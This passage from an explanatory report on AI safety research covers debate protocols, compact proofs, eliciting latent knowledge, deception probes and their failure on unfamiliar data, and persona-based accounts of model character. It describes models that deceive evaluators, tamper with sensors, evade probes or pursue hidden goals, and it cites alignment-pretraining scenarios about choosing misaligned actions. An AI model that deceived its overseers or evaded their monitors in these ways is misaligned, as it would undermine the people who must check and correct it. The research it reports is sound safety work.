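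The protocol therefore needs arguments that small errors can't overturn. To define this, take an argument with *q* subclaims and a rule for working out the conclusion from their truth values. Now consider any probability distribution over those truth values that gets each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero and every such distribution,

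P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

This has to hold at every point that the debate might reach.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If we pick that quarter at random, each supportive study is wrong with probability 1/4, and the conclusion changes with probability 1, which is four times as high. No other pattern of errors gives a higher ratio, so the claim is ρ-stable with ρ = 4, whether there are thirty studies or three thousand.

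The 100-step argument is not stable for ρ = 4. When exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong, ε is 1/100 and the conclusion changes with probability 1, so ρ must be at least 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that mathematical proofs may depend this precisely on their parts. They suggest debaters could write those parts in a form a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence.

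A low ρ also reduces the number of debates needed for a useful training signal, which grows roughly as ρ^d, where *d* is the number of levels of subclaims. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, that number is about 1,000 if every subclaim is necessary. If all ten are true and the conclusion needs only a majority of them, ρ is 2 and the number is about 8. However, the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The paper therefore treats *q* as a small constant, and a debate about hundreds of studies would have to handle them in small groups.

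Stability matters only for an honest Alice. If this premise fails, an honest Alice may lose even though she is right, which makes the protocol less useful. But instability does not help a dishonest Alice win, so the protocol doesn't start to accept false answers.

The guarantee against false answers also assumes that the human judgements at the end are correct and that training produces a Bob who responds well to whatever Alice does. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him by a procedure that needs the true answers and so can't be run in practice. Experiments would have to test whether ordinary training finds such a Bob, and a safety case based on debate would need that evidence as well as the theorem.

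An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. That definition used conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected one limits the overall chance that each subclaim is wrong. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. Anyone who recorded only "assumes stability" from the earlier version would need to check which definition they relied on.

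*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for any problem that efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. This limits the judge's work but doesn't make it easier for the debaters to find flaws. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single AI system and no opponent.

### Using structure to find a proof

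*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of the algorithm a model has learned to prove lower bounds on the model's accuracy. The explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's algorithm from its weights.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers found that a model's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in that number, and that the model then copies whatever it attends to. The other parts of the model hardly affect the answer.

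One way to prove a bound is to run the model on all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the input multiplies the work by 64. Knowing the algorithm allows shortcuts. For this kind of transformer, Gross and colleagues proved that a model handles an input correctly if it is correct on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, so they needed to check only those. Their fastest proofs also replaced parts of the model with simpler approximations.

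In total they devised 102 proof strategies. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
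| Approximate another component and bound the error crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

All of these bounds are true, including the last one, which is useless. Each proof combines a general argument with a computation on the weights. The argument shows that, for any model of this architecture, the computation never returns a number higher than the model's real accuracy. The proof assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so a wrong explanation of the model's structure loosens the bound without making it false. For example, if researchers believed that a model always copied the largest number when it sometimes copied the last one, the proof would count the doubtful cases as errors and guarantee a lower accuracy.

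Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this link between understanding and tightness. One of their approximations treats attention as depending on a single pattern in the weights. Among proofs of similar length that use this approximation, bounds were tighter for models that fit it better, although in the clearest case the fit explained only about 41% of the variation in tightness.

The guarantee also depends on a formal definition of success and a specified distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues could easily define success as outputting the largest number, and they drew the inputs uniformly at random. Researchers have no equivalent definition or distribution for deception in a chatbot's conversations.

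Assuming the worst case can make a proof's bound much weaker when errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated several of the matrices involved in attention, the actual error remained small. But their proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, so the resulting bound was trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across a network's layers. If they are right, this would be a serious obstacle for models with dozens of layers.

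Progress since 2024 has been modest. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have obtained useful bounds for small models trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock) and on related operations from group theory. The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that people have written them by hand. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses the MLP, a type of layer that most transformers have but the models of Gross and colleagues did not. Earlier researchers had described what this layer does in modular addition models only by listing its output for every input, which is impractical for larger inputs.

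Related methods prove narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can certify facts about a model's attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for all small changes to a given input. These guarantees do not cover inputs further away, whereas a compact proof covers the whole distribution. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) identifies the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, with provable guarantees, but it relies on verification software that is still limited for the most advanced models.

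### Planning for the worst case

Paul Christiano takes a more ambitious approach in *My research methodology*. He wants to prevent what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He observes that most ways of preventing this depend on what neural networks learn, how they generalize and how they change with scale. He looks for training methods that would work regardless.

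To test a proposed method, he tries to tell a plausible story in which someone uses it and still ends up with an egregiously misaligned system. He fills in more and more detail about what the network might have learned. If the details contradict one another, he backtracks and tries a different story. If the story remains plausible, he looks for a new method or adds an assumption. He doesn't have to show that the story is likely. The method also has to be competitive, so a developer can't pass the test by building something much less capable.

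*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out a central problem for this kind of research. In an example that the Alignment Forum page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* quotes from the report, a model predicts what cameras will show if someone carries out a plan. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was happening. The model may "know" about the tampering, in the sense that it uses this fact in its predictions, and the problem is to train it to tell us.

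An obvious method is to ask questions whose answers people can check, and reward the model for correct answers. Ideally, the model becomes a direct translator, which reports the information it has. But it could instead become a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe after looking at the evidence. Both get the same reward as long as people judge correctly. Their answers differ when the cameras show something false, which is when the answer matters most. In Christiano's approach, the human simulator counts as a counterexample to the method, even if nobody has seen a model become one.

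In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this counterexample into a theorem. They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI system considers most probable. They assume that training does not favour one system over another when both perform equally well, and that the evaluator will make mistakes in some situation outside training. Training may then produce a system that simulates the evaluator, even if every judgement during training was correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, any system that performs optimally must simulate the evaluator.

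A model that checks computer code illustrates the first case. An engineer labels many examples, all correctly. The model might learn to predict whether code is correct or to predict the engineer's label. If someone later shows it code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, it will report the bug only if it learned to predict whether code is correct.

The main argument for working this way is that if a method works for any model training could plausibly produce, it would still work after a change of architecture and would cover systems nobody has built yet. The search is also quick, because researchers can reject a bad idea by thinking of a counterexample, without training a model.

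The argument against doing without assumptions is that the problem may have no solution when stated so generally. Real networks may have helpful structure that a worst-case method cannot rely on. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes usually recovered the right answer from the activations anyway. A researcher who refuses to assume that this will continue gives up a method that often works today, and may not find a replacement before powerful systems arrive.

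Friedl and colleagues prove that training which depends only on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, but they don't show that dishonesty is likely. Real training may favour either the direct translator or the human simulator, perhaps because one is simpler, though nobody knows which one that would be. Developers could also look inside the model, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability as future work. Either option would again require an assumption about structure. The theorem also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and without this it may be unclear what an honest answer is.

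A worst-case method can also rest on unstated assumptions, because researchers have to decide which outcomes of training are plausible and may not think of the one that occurs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the 2021 report, has since worked on breaking models into parts. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the aim as finding parts that are each harmless and cannot combine to cause harm. Looking at one neuron at a time would not be enough, because deception could arise from how neurons interact.

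### What each result loses when models change

The table compares the effects of two changes, retraining a model with the same architecture and moving to a new architecture.

| Result | After retraining | After a change of architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Debate theorem | Still true, but researchers must check again that the debaters meet its premises | The same, and doubly-efficient debate also needs a model that can still write out its reasoning |
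| Compact proof | The old bound no longer applies, but rerunning the computation gives a valid new one | The general argument may not apply, so researchers may need a new proof |
| Worst-case method, if anyone finds one | Nothing | Nothing, unless the new architecture makes a new counterexample plausible |

Compact proofs let researchers see when their picture of the model has stopped being accurate, an advantage the table doesn't show. If retraining changes the algorithm the model uses, the guaranteed accuracy falls. Prover-estimator debate provides a weaker warning. When Alice can't find stable arguments she can support, her average reward should drop below a known level, but only if Bob plays well. If Bob is poorly trained, Alice could win with false claims and keep her reward high.

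The original form of debate gives no such warning. If Bob can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, the judge sees Alice win in the usual way. A worst-case method could also fail unnoticed if its designers overlooked a counterexample. Developers who believed it would survive any change would have little reason to test it again.

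## The premise that concepts are stored as directions

The deception probe relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that use the term, 447 of them from 2025. It found that many cite the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

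Part of the trouble is that the phrase covers several claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is a family of hypotheses. Three claims matter most for safety methods:

- Reading: a linear classifier can tell from the activations whether a concept is present.
- Changing: adding a vector to the activations changes that concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone.
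- Decomposing: each activation is a sum of a few meaningful directions from a very large set.

A model can satisfy one of these without the others. Suppose a model's activations contain only two numbers. The first is 1 for French text and 0 for English, and the second is 1 for text about a man and 0 for text about a woman. If all the French texts in the training set are about men and all the English ones are about women, the French texts are at (1, 1) and the English ones are at (0, 0). A classifier that adds the two numbers and labels a text French when the total is above 1 gets every training text right. But it gives the same score to an English text about a man, at (0, 1), and a French text about a woman, at (1, 0). Adding the classifier's direction to an English text about a woman would make it French and change the woman to a man.

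### The formal version

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the claims about reading and changing precise. They study the last step of a language model, where the model has turned the text so far, *x*, into a vector λ(*x*) and compares it with a vector γ(*y*) for each possible next word *y*:

P(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*))

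The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. In this scheme, the concept "male to female" has a direction γ_W if the difference between the two word vectors is a positive multiple of γ_W for every pair of words that differ only in that concept. So γ(queen) − γ(king) has to point the same way as γ(woman) − γ(man). The claim about reading then follows in one line:

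log [P(queen | *x*) / P(king | *x*)] = λ(*x*) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(*x*) · γ_W

Here α is a positive number that depends on the pair of words, so the same direction predicts both the choice between "queen" and "king" and the choice between "woman" and "man". A probe fitted to transcripts has no such guarantee. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also learn to detect whether text is about men.

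To change the concept, researchers need a vector that has a positive dot product with γ_W and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept that can vary independently. Adding it to λ(*x*) raises the odds of "queen" over "king" but doesn't affect the odds of French over English. This vector generally differs from the one used for reading, but Park and colleagues show that the two coincide under a particular way of measuring angles, which they call the causal inner product. They have to choose how to measure angles because training does not fix them. Stretching all the word vectors and shrinking the context vectors to match would leave every prediction the same.

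Park and colleagues found directions for a variety of concepts in LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. However, Lee and colleagues note that the theory covers only the last layer, whereas probes and added vectors usually work best in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. Park and colleagues also predict that the directions for independent concepts will be at right angles, but *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that such right angles occur almost everywhere. Even two random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so finding right angles is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems.

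### Storing more concepts than there are dimensions

A model has a few thousand numbers per token and presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how a network can do this through superposition, storing more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

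Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two numbers. When the features were often active, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

If the five directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart, dot products give the value the network would read for each feature.

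| Active features | Reading for 1 | For 2 | For 3 | For 4 | For 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only feature 1 is active, the network can discard the false readings of 0.31 by ignoring anything below a threshold. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, the highest reading is for feature 2, which isn't active. Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active together.

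Larger networks have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a model can store exponentially many features even if it must also read each one linearly. But the directions still overlap, so an unusual combination of topics in a conversation could raise or lower a deception probe's score. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of what they saw in toy networks carries over to real ones.

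### Which safety methods need which claim

Three common methods rely on different parts of the hypothesis.

| Method | What has to be true | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | A classifier can read deception from the activations in the conversations the model will have | The model using that direction to produce its answer |
| Steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change behaviour | The vector changes the intended concept by a predictable amount, and little else | A full list of the model's concepts |
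| Sparse autoencoder | Activations are sums of a few directions, and training finds the ones the model uses | Labelled examples of each concept |

Lee and colleagues stress the difference between a model forming a representation and using it. A successful probe shows only that the information is there. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes as expected. A monitor for deception doesn't need this second test, because a representation that is only a by-product of deception would reveal a lie just as well as one that causes it.

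Steering needs the stronger claim, which holds only within limits. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that models almost certainly do not encode all features as linear directions. It also finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features, and that the effect of steering often grows steadily with the size of the added vector over a useful range. Anyone who relies on steering should therefore state that range as part of the claim.

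A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalises both the error in the rewritten activation and the number of directions it uses. Lee and colleagues describe the best-known success, in which researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened it, the model's output turned to the bridge. Some researchers hoped to list every concept a model uses, including any dangerous ones.

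### Concepts that are not single directions

The claim that models store every concept as a single direction has clear counterexamples. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another.

A feature counts as truly two-dimensional only if it can't be split into simpler parts. Latitude and longitude could fail this test because they might vary independently, and dog breeds could fail because only one is active at a time. The circle of weekdays does well on the test, which is a matter of degree rather than pass or fail.

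Engels and colleagues then asked models questions such as what day is two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. To see whether the models used the circle, the researchers moved each model's point on it to a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so finding a representation in a model doesn't mean the model can do anything useful with it.

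The effect on a safety method depends on which claim the method relies on. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal intervals around the circle. Along the direction (1, 0), Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, and the other days score below zero. A classifier with a threshold of 0.8 can still tell whether the day is Monday, but this score can't separate Tuesday from Sunday. Adding the same vector to every day also can't move each one to the next, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation.

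Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in one sense, since each lies in a plane. They found few other interpretable examples, and don't know whether such features are rare or their search missed them. The shape of the weekday feature is also disputed. They had found that "very late on Monday" sits closer to Tuesday, as if the model moved smoothly around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether the surrounding text shifts the point instead. It takes 49,678 excerpts of ordinary text that end in a weekday and substitutes each of the seven days for the last word. Its title suggests that the points form spokes rather than a ring.

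Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) report a more radical exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single list of numbers, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks stored each symbol's position in the sequence as a magnitude, a little like storing 3 and then 5 as 3.5, where the size of each digit's contribution shows its place. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because decoding them requires peeling off one layer to reach the next.

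They tested this by swapping one stored symbol for another. Swaps that assumed a separate set of directions for each position never worked in networks with 48 or 64 numbers and always worked in networks with 1,024. Swaps based on magnitude worked 83–95% of the time at every size. All the networks could do the task, so a search for directions in the small ones would have found nothing even though the information was there and controlled the output. These were tiny networks with an artificial task, and the larger ones did learn directions. The results are therefore evidence that other codes are possible, but not that large language models use them for deception.

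A failed search can also mean that researchers were looking for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were 62–75% accurate, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

### Sparse autoencoders compared with simple probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in prompts that differ from the training prompts. The autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

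Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same across a wider set of uses. The autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that probes built on sparse autoencoders didn't consistently beat other methods in difficult conditions, such as those where a simple probe might struggle.

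Researchers disagree about what these results imply for the premise. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that probes might not generalize better even if an autoencoder decomposed activations perfectly. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he would have been content with slightly worse results, but that such a gap suggests the autoencoders didn't find the right concepts. If so, either the model doesn't really have a concept of harmful intent, or the autoencoders are bad at finding it.

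Marks has a good objection to the conclusion that models don't store concepts as sparse sums of directions. But the experiments do count against a claim that matters more in practice, that today's autoencoders reliably find the directions a safety monitor needs. Linear probes worked well on the same task, so evidence for the claim about reading doesn't necessarily support the claim about decomposing.

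### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

Researchers usually evaluate deception probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive transcript higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Kumar cites an AUROC of 0.999 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 for a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B.

Kumar's own probes did equally well until he tested them on other kinds of deception. He used three datasets of 2,000 transcripts each: false answers given on instruction, deception by a character in a role-play, and statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. The table gives the AUROC scores for the largest Gemma 3 model.

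| Training data | Tested on instructed false answers | On role-play | On contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.15 is much worse than guessing and means the probe usually ranks the honest transcript as the more deceptive one. Choosing a layer better suited to the test data made no real difference. The earlier example of a conditional claim assumed that the same direction marks every kind of deception, and that premise would fail badly here.

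Kumar's comparison of one-dimensional and five-dimensional probes is less convincing evidence against a single direction. The one-dimensional probes scored only 0.61–0.80, compared with 0.91–0.99 for the five-dimensional ones, but their one dimension was the direction in which the activations varied most, which may have little to do with deception. The ordinary linear probes also read a single direction each, and they scored at least 0.998. So a single direction works very well within one dataset, and problems arise when researchers expect it to work on others.

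Some of this trouble comes from training probes on narrow data. When the writing style changed, the largest model's probe did no better than chance. After Kumar added transcripts in four styles to the training data, the average score on four other styles rose to 0.983. However, all the deception in these experiments came from instructions, and Kumar leaves open whether the results apply to a model that deceives without being told to.

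*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe improved on the baseline by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when a probe was matched to each type of deception. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit because the researchers chose the matches after seeing the results, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that developers could get some of it if they knew in advance which type to look for.

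A related problem affects probes for truth. If a model answers honestly in every training transcript, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are always the same, and a probe could learn either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes fitted only to such transcripts scored near zero when the model answered falsely. Probes fitted to a mixture of honest and deceptive transcripts scored 1.000 at the same layer, even on a model that had learned to deceive because training rewarded it, so the activations still contained the information about truth. The same paper cites a result by Taufeeque and colleagues that is more worrying for developers who update their models. After reinforcement learning that did not take the probes into account, the probes' average score on unfamiliar data across four models was 0.376, with large differences between the models.

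The evidence from commercial use concerns misuse, not deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simple linear probe averages its score over all the tokens, so 50 suspicious tokens in a prompt of 10,000 make up only 0.5% of the average. Probes that pass each token's activation through a small non-linear network and keep the highest scores did better on long prompts. The best probes were about as accurate as using Gemini itself as the classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed probes that Google has deployed. These probes require only that a small network can extract the concept, not that the concept is a direction. They still struggled with deliberate attempts to evade them.

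### When other features fit the premise too

A probe usually needs labelled examples, which are hard to get if people don't know the answers. Burns and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Is Paris in France?" and writes two statements, one with the answer yes and the other with the answer no. A probe assigns each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

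(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The method also removes the average difference between the yes and no statements, so the probe can't simply detect the word "yes".

The probe receives no labels showing which answers are correct. The method relies on the premise that truth satisfies this rule about negation and that few other features in a language model do.

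*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proves that arbitrary features satisfy it too. A probe could track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as having an even number of words. If the number is even, the probe gives 1 to the yes statement and 0 to the no statement, and if it is odd, the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the probe gets a perfect score. But it would also give probability 1 to the statement that the Moon is made of cheese, because "Is the Moon made of cheese?" has six words.

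The proof doesn't establish which feature the probe will find in a real model. Farquhar and colleagues found that it tends to be the most prominent one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method therefore assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between yes and no is removed. That might be true for some models and questions, but it is a much riskier assumption than a rule of logic. What a person would believe also obeys the rule about negation, so the method can't rule out the human simulator described earlier.

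It is therefore not enough to assume that the concept we want has a certain property. Researchers also need to show that no other prominent feature has it, and a high score on questions with known answers doesn't show this if another such feature would give the same answers. Burns and colleagues did at least state that few other features would qualify, which let others check the claim with a few lines of algebra.

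### What happens without a limit to linear maps

The claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm is stronger than the claim that a concept can be read from it. Researchers often test the stronger claim with causal abstraction. They choose a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, change the activations that correspond to one variable, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The weekday experiment has roughly this form, with the circle as the map and the day as the variable.

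Most papers use linear maps, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any network maps to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. Roughly, if the activations contain enough information to identify the input, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variables itself, so a match is no evidence of what the network does.

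So the meaning of a finding that a model implements some algorithm depends in large part on which maps are allowed. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss codes like the onion representations. If they also allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept to get a better match. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

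Csordás and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their swaps used a very restricted non-linear map, in which a simple formula sets the scale for each position. Such a map is too constrained to do the network's task by itself, so its success is evidence about the network. This approach works when researchers can guess the form of the encoding in advance, which is much harder for a concept like deception.

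The dilemma matters less for monitoring. If a non-linear probe detects cyberattack requests, the developer doesn't need to know whether the model had already distinguished them from other requests or the probe did part of that computation. But the developer can't then cite the probe's success as evidence about how the model represents cyberattacks.

### The narrowest premise the evidence supports

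Models don't store all concepts as directions, and the claim that they store some this way is too weak to support a safety method. Lee and colleagues add that the weaker claim is very hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample wasn't one of the concepts they meant.

One proposal is to state the linear representation hypothesis for one concept at a time. Researchers specify the model, where in the model they take the activations, the concept and how to label it, the set of inputs, and a tolerance ε. The model represents the concept linearly in that setting if some linear classifier on those activations has an average error of at most ε on those inputs. That the model uses this representation is a separate claim, and testing it requires an experiment that changes the activations.

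For the deception probe, the evidence supports a premise like this:

> At this layer of this version of the model, a linear classifier fitted to varied transcripts of one kind of instructed deception separates new transcripts of that kind from honest ones, in the same range of styles and contexts, with an error rate of at most ε.

A developer who wants to detect three kinds of deception needs to test this premise for each of them, or fit one classifier to all three and test that. Even if the premise holds, the direction may not represent deception, since Kumar's probes may be responding to the instruction to lie. To use such a probe on a model that deceives without instructions, the developer has to add the premise that instructed and uninstructed deception produce similar activations, and there is still little evidence for that.

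## The premise that a model's character comes from human text

A probe fitted to instructed deception would be more likely to catch uninstructed deception if the model represented all deceivers in much the same way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect this, arguing that a language model builds its assistant's character out of characters it learned from its pretraining text. If so, the model should represent an assistant that is deceiving someone much as it represents deceptive people in that text.

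In their account, a model learns to simulate characters by learning to predict text. To continue a story in which David secretly wants the job that Linda has asked him to recommend her for, a model has to work out what both of them want and know. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that one. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is original, and they credit earlier discussions including janus's *Simulators* (2022) and *Conditioning Predictive Models* by Hubinger and colleagues (2023).

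Conditioning a model means giving it text that makes some continuations more likely than others. If a base model's context contains fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, it will probably continue a fifteenth in the same way, although nobody has trained it to be helpful. A strong version of the persona account treats fine-tuning as further conditioning, so that each training example is evidence about which character is speaking. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, partly because post-trained models have some internal features that their base models lack.

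The claim that a model's character comes from human text combines three premises, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

| Premise | What it claims | What it would let researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Pretraining on human text gives a model human-like concepts and characters | Use text about people to find how the model represents traits such as deceptiveness |
| Selection | Later training mostly selects among these characters and refines the result | Predict how a trained behaviour generalises by asking what sort of character would behave that way |
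| Persistence | Further reinforcement learning does not override the selection | Keep relying on conclusions about the model's character after more training |

Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to say that it doesn't know them would reward a lie, so the selection premise predicts that the model will become more willing to lie elsewhere. Training it to say that it can't share them should avoid this. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits correlated in pretraining data, which would explain why training one trait also changes others.

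### Experiments that change the pretraining text

Some behaviour is hard to explain without the supply premise. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reply with a remark about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. This goal is common in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged it.

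In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the premise by varying models' training data. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

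The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the system's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

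| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The experiment supports the supply premise, since pretraining on documents about AI systems changed how the models predicted an AI assistant would behave. But AI models wrote the synthetic documents, so the experiment shows that character can come from pretraining text whether or not people wrote it.

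Some of these differences remained after the models received the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. But the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one, which would be unexpected if models simply imitated the AIs they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They also acknowledge that their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the differences persist.

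In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote the character they wanted into the pretraining text. They had a model add short first-person reflections to about 10% of the documents, which commented on the content in line with a written constitution. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with these reflections throughout pretraining, only in its last stage, or not at all.

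The models then faced moral dilemmas that training had not targeted. Reflections throughout pretraining reduced misaligned choices by about 18 percentage points compared with no reflections, and by about 19 compared with reflections only in the last stage. With a smaller model and a fifth of the data, the reductions were only about 2 and 4 points. Tice and colleagues, however, got most of the benefit by adding their documents in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, their model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout. The two experiments used different documents and tests, so it's hard to say how much the timing matters.

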